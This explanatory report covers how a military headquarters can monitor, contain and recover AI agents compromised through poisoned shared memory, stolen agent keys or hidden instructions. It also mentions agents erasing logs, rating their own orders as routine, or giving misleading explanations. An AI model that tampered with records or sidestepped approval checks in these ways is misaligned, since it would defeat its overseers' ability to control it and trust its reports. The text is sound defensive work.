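The false order for 40 trucks in the earlier example would now need approval from two officers. This helps only if the second officer traces the sources independently, because two people looking at the same misleading screen can make the same mistake.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, never the agent, to decide when an action needs human approval. Otherwise, a corrupted supply planner could label its own order as routine. Limits on what the agent can order should also be built into the ordering tool, not only written in the agent's instructions, because Turner reports an NCSC warning that constraints can disappear when software compresses the history of a long task to fit the model's input.

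The agencies propose that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and that several agents and a human approve those with high stakes. Approval by several agents would add little protection in a headquarters where four agents share a model. A fixed limit on trucks protects the system whether one agent is corrupted or all four are.

Agents can move up a level as they prove reliable. Army Cyber Command takes this approach with the agents it began building in April 2026. MeriTalk reports that the Army's principal cyber adviser warned against letting fears slow adoption. The NCSC suggests running early experiments during office hours, when more people can supervise, and extending them to nights and weekends once the controls have worked. A headquarters at war would need people supervising at night from the start, because an adversary can choose when to attack.

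### What to record

Even a tightly limited agent needs monitoring. Greenberg's *NCSC Releases New Guidance on Secure Agentic AI Deployment* quotes the British agency as saying that an agent an organisation can't understand, monitor or contain "is not ready for deployment".

For each step an agent takes, the headquarters should record:

- the request, the agent's identity and the model version
- every document and memory entry the agent read
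- every message, memory entry and tool call it produced
- the permissions it used, received or passed on
- any refusal by a tool, and any approval, with what the officer saw

Many systems record what an agent writes but not what it reads. After an attack, staff need both records to find out which conclusions came from a false entry. They also need records of changes to keys and permissions, and of the network traffic around the agents, because an intruder may do something that no agent reports.

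The Cipher Brief column says software should log why an agent chose a course of action. Such an explanation can help, but the model writes it, and a corrupted or mistaken model can give a convincing reason that had little to do with its choice. The original inputs are more useful because staff can replay the decision with one item removed to see whether it changes. The five countries' agencies recommend alarms that trigger when an agent's actions differ from its stated intention.

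Storing all this is easier than reading it. If each of the seven agents calls its model 500 times a day, with about 80,000 characters of input each time, the calls produce 280 megabytes of text a day, which fits easily on an ordinary disk. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 3,000 hours to read it. Much of the text is repeated, so software can store each document once and search the rest for warning signs.

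### Keeping logs away from agents

An agent that can change the logs can erase the evidence of what it did, whether an adversary controls it or it has misunderstood a request to tidy up. The five countries' agencies recommend running agents in separate areas with no write access to logs, and holding any request to delete records until a human has reviewed it.

Ordinary software around each agent can send a copy of every event to a separate server, which accepts new records but no changes to existing ones. Each record can include a hash of the one before, so that a missing or altered record breaks the chain. An intruder who controls the server could rebuild the whole chain, so the headquarters should regularly copy the latest hash to a system that someone else controls.

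The logs also need protection from unauthorised readers, because they contain much of what the agents have read, including truck routes and secret reports. Yang and colleagues point out that monitoring more of the system may detect more, but it also concentrates sensitive information and control in one place. If the headquarters uses another agent to search the logs, hidden instructions in a recorded document could mislead that agent too, so it should be able to raise alarms but not dismiss them.

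### Signs of an attack

A log can look normal during an attack. The agencies describe a hypothetical procurement agent with excessive permissions. An intruder takes over a minor tool the agent uses, then changes contracts and approves payments. The audit log records these as routine actions by a trusted agent. Staff therefore have to compare the log with other evidence, such as the work the coordinator assigned.

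| Suspected problem | Signs | Possible innocent cause |
|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Failed signatures, a name missing from the registry, or a tool call that matches no assigned task | An expired key, a wrong clock or an unrecorded update |
| Duplication | One key in use on two computers, repeated serial numbers, or activity while the agent should be off | A restart or a planned move to a backup computer |
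| Poisoning | Many conclusions that depend on one new source, a sudden change in judgements about one place, or forecasts that disagree with physical counts | A real change in the enemy's behaviour |

Signs of spoofing and cloning come mostly from keys and connections, so a technician can often resolve them in minutes. Poisoning is harder to distinguish from real events. If five reports about the northern bridge arrive in an hour, an adversary may have planted them, or the enemy may really be there. An alarm about possible poisoning should therefore trigger a drone check, and should never hide the threat warning from the officer.

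The agencies also recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. An adversary could exploit such a rule by forging suspicious messages in the supply planner's name until the software shut the planner down. Limiting the planner to recommendations instead of shutting it down would reduce this damage. Messages that fail a signature check should count as evidence against the sender's connection, not the real planner.

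### Isolating agents and revoking access

Suppose an intruder copies the movement tracker's key and starts writing false tracks to shared memory at 02:00 on a busy night. Staff notice at 08:00 that the tracker has been connecting from two computers.

Staff first isolate the affected parts by blocking new entries to shared memory, disconnecting both computers, and holding every order not yet carried out. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" at once. Turner reports that this may require stopping the agents' own software, cutting network access, and cutting the link between the agents and the servers that run their models. If possible, staff copy the memory and the state of the running programs before switching anything off, since this evidence may disappear, but they should not delay isolation for long to do so if trucks are about to leave.

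They then revoke access, which takes more than cancelling the tracker's key. The intruder may have used the key to obtain other tokens, delegate tasks or create sub-agents, and some services may keep allowing access based on an earlier decision until staff clear it. Yang and colleagues warn that revocation alone may not recover permissions, credentials or stored information that have already spread. Staff should issue a new key only after finding out how the intruder got the old one, or the new key may be stolen the same way.

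### Planning by hand

The units still need fuel and ammunition while staff investigate. The headquarters switches to the fixed delivery of 100 tonnes a day to each unit, using a paper or offline copy of last month's records. One officer takes urgent changes by radio, and another confirms them with the unit. Intelligence staff read reports about immediate threats first, which delays the routine ones.

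A headquarters that cuts staff because agents save time weakens its ability to return to manual work, since the people who did that work may be gone. MeriTalk reports that an agent built alongside the 101st Airborne Division cut one cyber task from 100 hours to 15. If a unit had reduced its staff in proportion, doing the task manually again would take almost seven times as many hours as the remaining staff had. These figures come from the leader of the task force that built the agent, and they don't concern supply planning.

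Official advice on preparation is general. The five countries' agencies recommend testing procedures to detect, contain and recover from a compromised agent, and designing systems to keep working in part when something fails. National Law Review's *Breaches Will Occur. Preparedness Helps You Contain Them* describes another statement by the same five countries, which advises organisations to assume that breaches will occur, train their teams and test their response plans. Neither gives a standard for how well a military staff should plan by hand after losing its agents.

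No published exercise appears to have measured this either. Armed forces may have run such exercises without publishing the results, but the public record can't show whether the fallback would work. A headquarters could find out by switching off its agents without warning during an exercise and keeping them off for 24 hours. It would measure how long staff took to produce a usable delivery plan, how many deliveries arrived on time, and how many urgent reports went unread. Repeating the exercise with half the experienced planners absent would show how much the result depended on them.

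### Tracing 240 false entries

While some staff plan by hand, others trace the damage. The intruder wrote 40 false entries an hour for six hours, or 240 in all. Other agents used some of these entries to write summaries, forecasts and draft orders, which led to further items.

If every two affected items led, on average, to one more, the 240 false entries would produce 120 further items, which would produce 60 more, and so on. The total would be 240 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or about 480. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 40 hours of work, or ten hours for a team of four. If staff deleted only the intruder's entries, about 240 affected items would remain.

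| Average further items from each affected item | Total to review after six hours | Total to review after two hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 300 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 480 | 160 |
| 0.8 | 1,200 | 400 |

Finding the attack after two hours instead of six cuts the work by two-thirds. Limiting reuse can help more, since reducing the average from 0.8 to 0.2 cuts the total by three-quarters. At an average of one or more, the number of affected items would keep growing until somebody stopped the agents. The formula assumes that reuse has ended and that each item depends on only one earlier item. It would count a summary that drew on two false entries twice, so the real total might be smaller.

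Not all 480 items will be wrong, because an agent may have read a false track and ignored it. Staff can review orders and threat warnings first and routine summaries later. Without a log of what each agent read, they could not separate the 480 items from everything else written since 02:00.

Some consequences will be outside the system. A partner force may have received a false summary, or an officer may remember the false tracks and use them in a briefing. Staff need to tell everyone who received an affected item which specific conclusion to discard. Yang and colleagues also list credentials, delegated permissions and newly created agents among the effects that can outlast the original attack.

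### Restoring and checking the system

The simplest repair is to restore the copy of shared memory saved at midnight, two hours before the first false entry. But this would also remove eight hours of genuine sightings and stock changes. Staff can recover these by checking the sources of the original reports received since midnight, then adding those reports to the restored copy. They should not add the agents' summaries, because those may contain the false tracks.

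Staff need to restore a backup made before the attack began, which may be long before they noticed it. If an intruder wrote a false entry three weeks before it was discovered, every backup made in those three weeks would contain it. Keeping older backups helps, although they take more work to bring up to date. If staff suspect the model itself, they also have to restore an earlier version that passed its tests, even though it may have flaws the supplier has since fixed.

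The headquarters then has to verify the repair. The agencies recommend attestation, in which an agent proves cryptographically that it is running unmodified code. This can detect altered software but can't show that the agent's memory is accurate. Staff should also compare the agents' plan with the manual one, count some of the stock, and repeat the questions whose answers the false tracks had affected. If they check 100 of 5,000 restored entries at random and find none false, up to about 3%, or 150 entries, could still be false. They should therefore also check every entry behind a pending order.

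The agents return to service one level of authority at a time. They might only read data on the first day and make recommendations alongside the manual planners on the second. They could reserve trucks again on the third day, and the supply-planning agent could submit orders after that if its advice had been sound. The authorising official should approve the return, because the original assurance case did not account for an intruder with a member's key. A commander short of planners will want to move faster, and can for decisions that are easy to reverse.

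Little research shows how well this sequence works. Yang and colleagues found that researchers had evaluated recovery less directly than prevention and containment. They emphasise that "containment is not recovery", because removing the source leaves its effects in place. Some researchers have proposed self-repairing memory systems, but a headquarters would need to test these on its own records before relying on them.

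It can also test its own staff with an exercise in which a tester plants 20 false entries in a copy of the system and secretly tracks everything the agents derive from them. If 40 items are affected and staff find 34, they have found 85%. At that rate, they would miss about 72 of the 480 items from the night attack. The tester should then check whether any of the missed items could still lead to an order, because one false track used to plan tomorrow's convoy matters more than many in old summaries.
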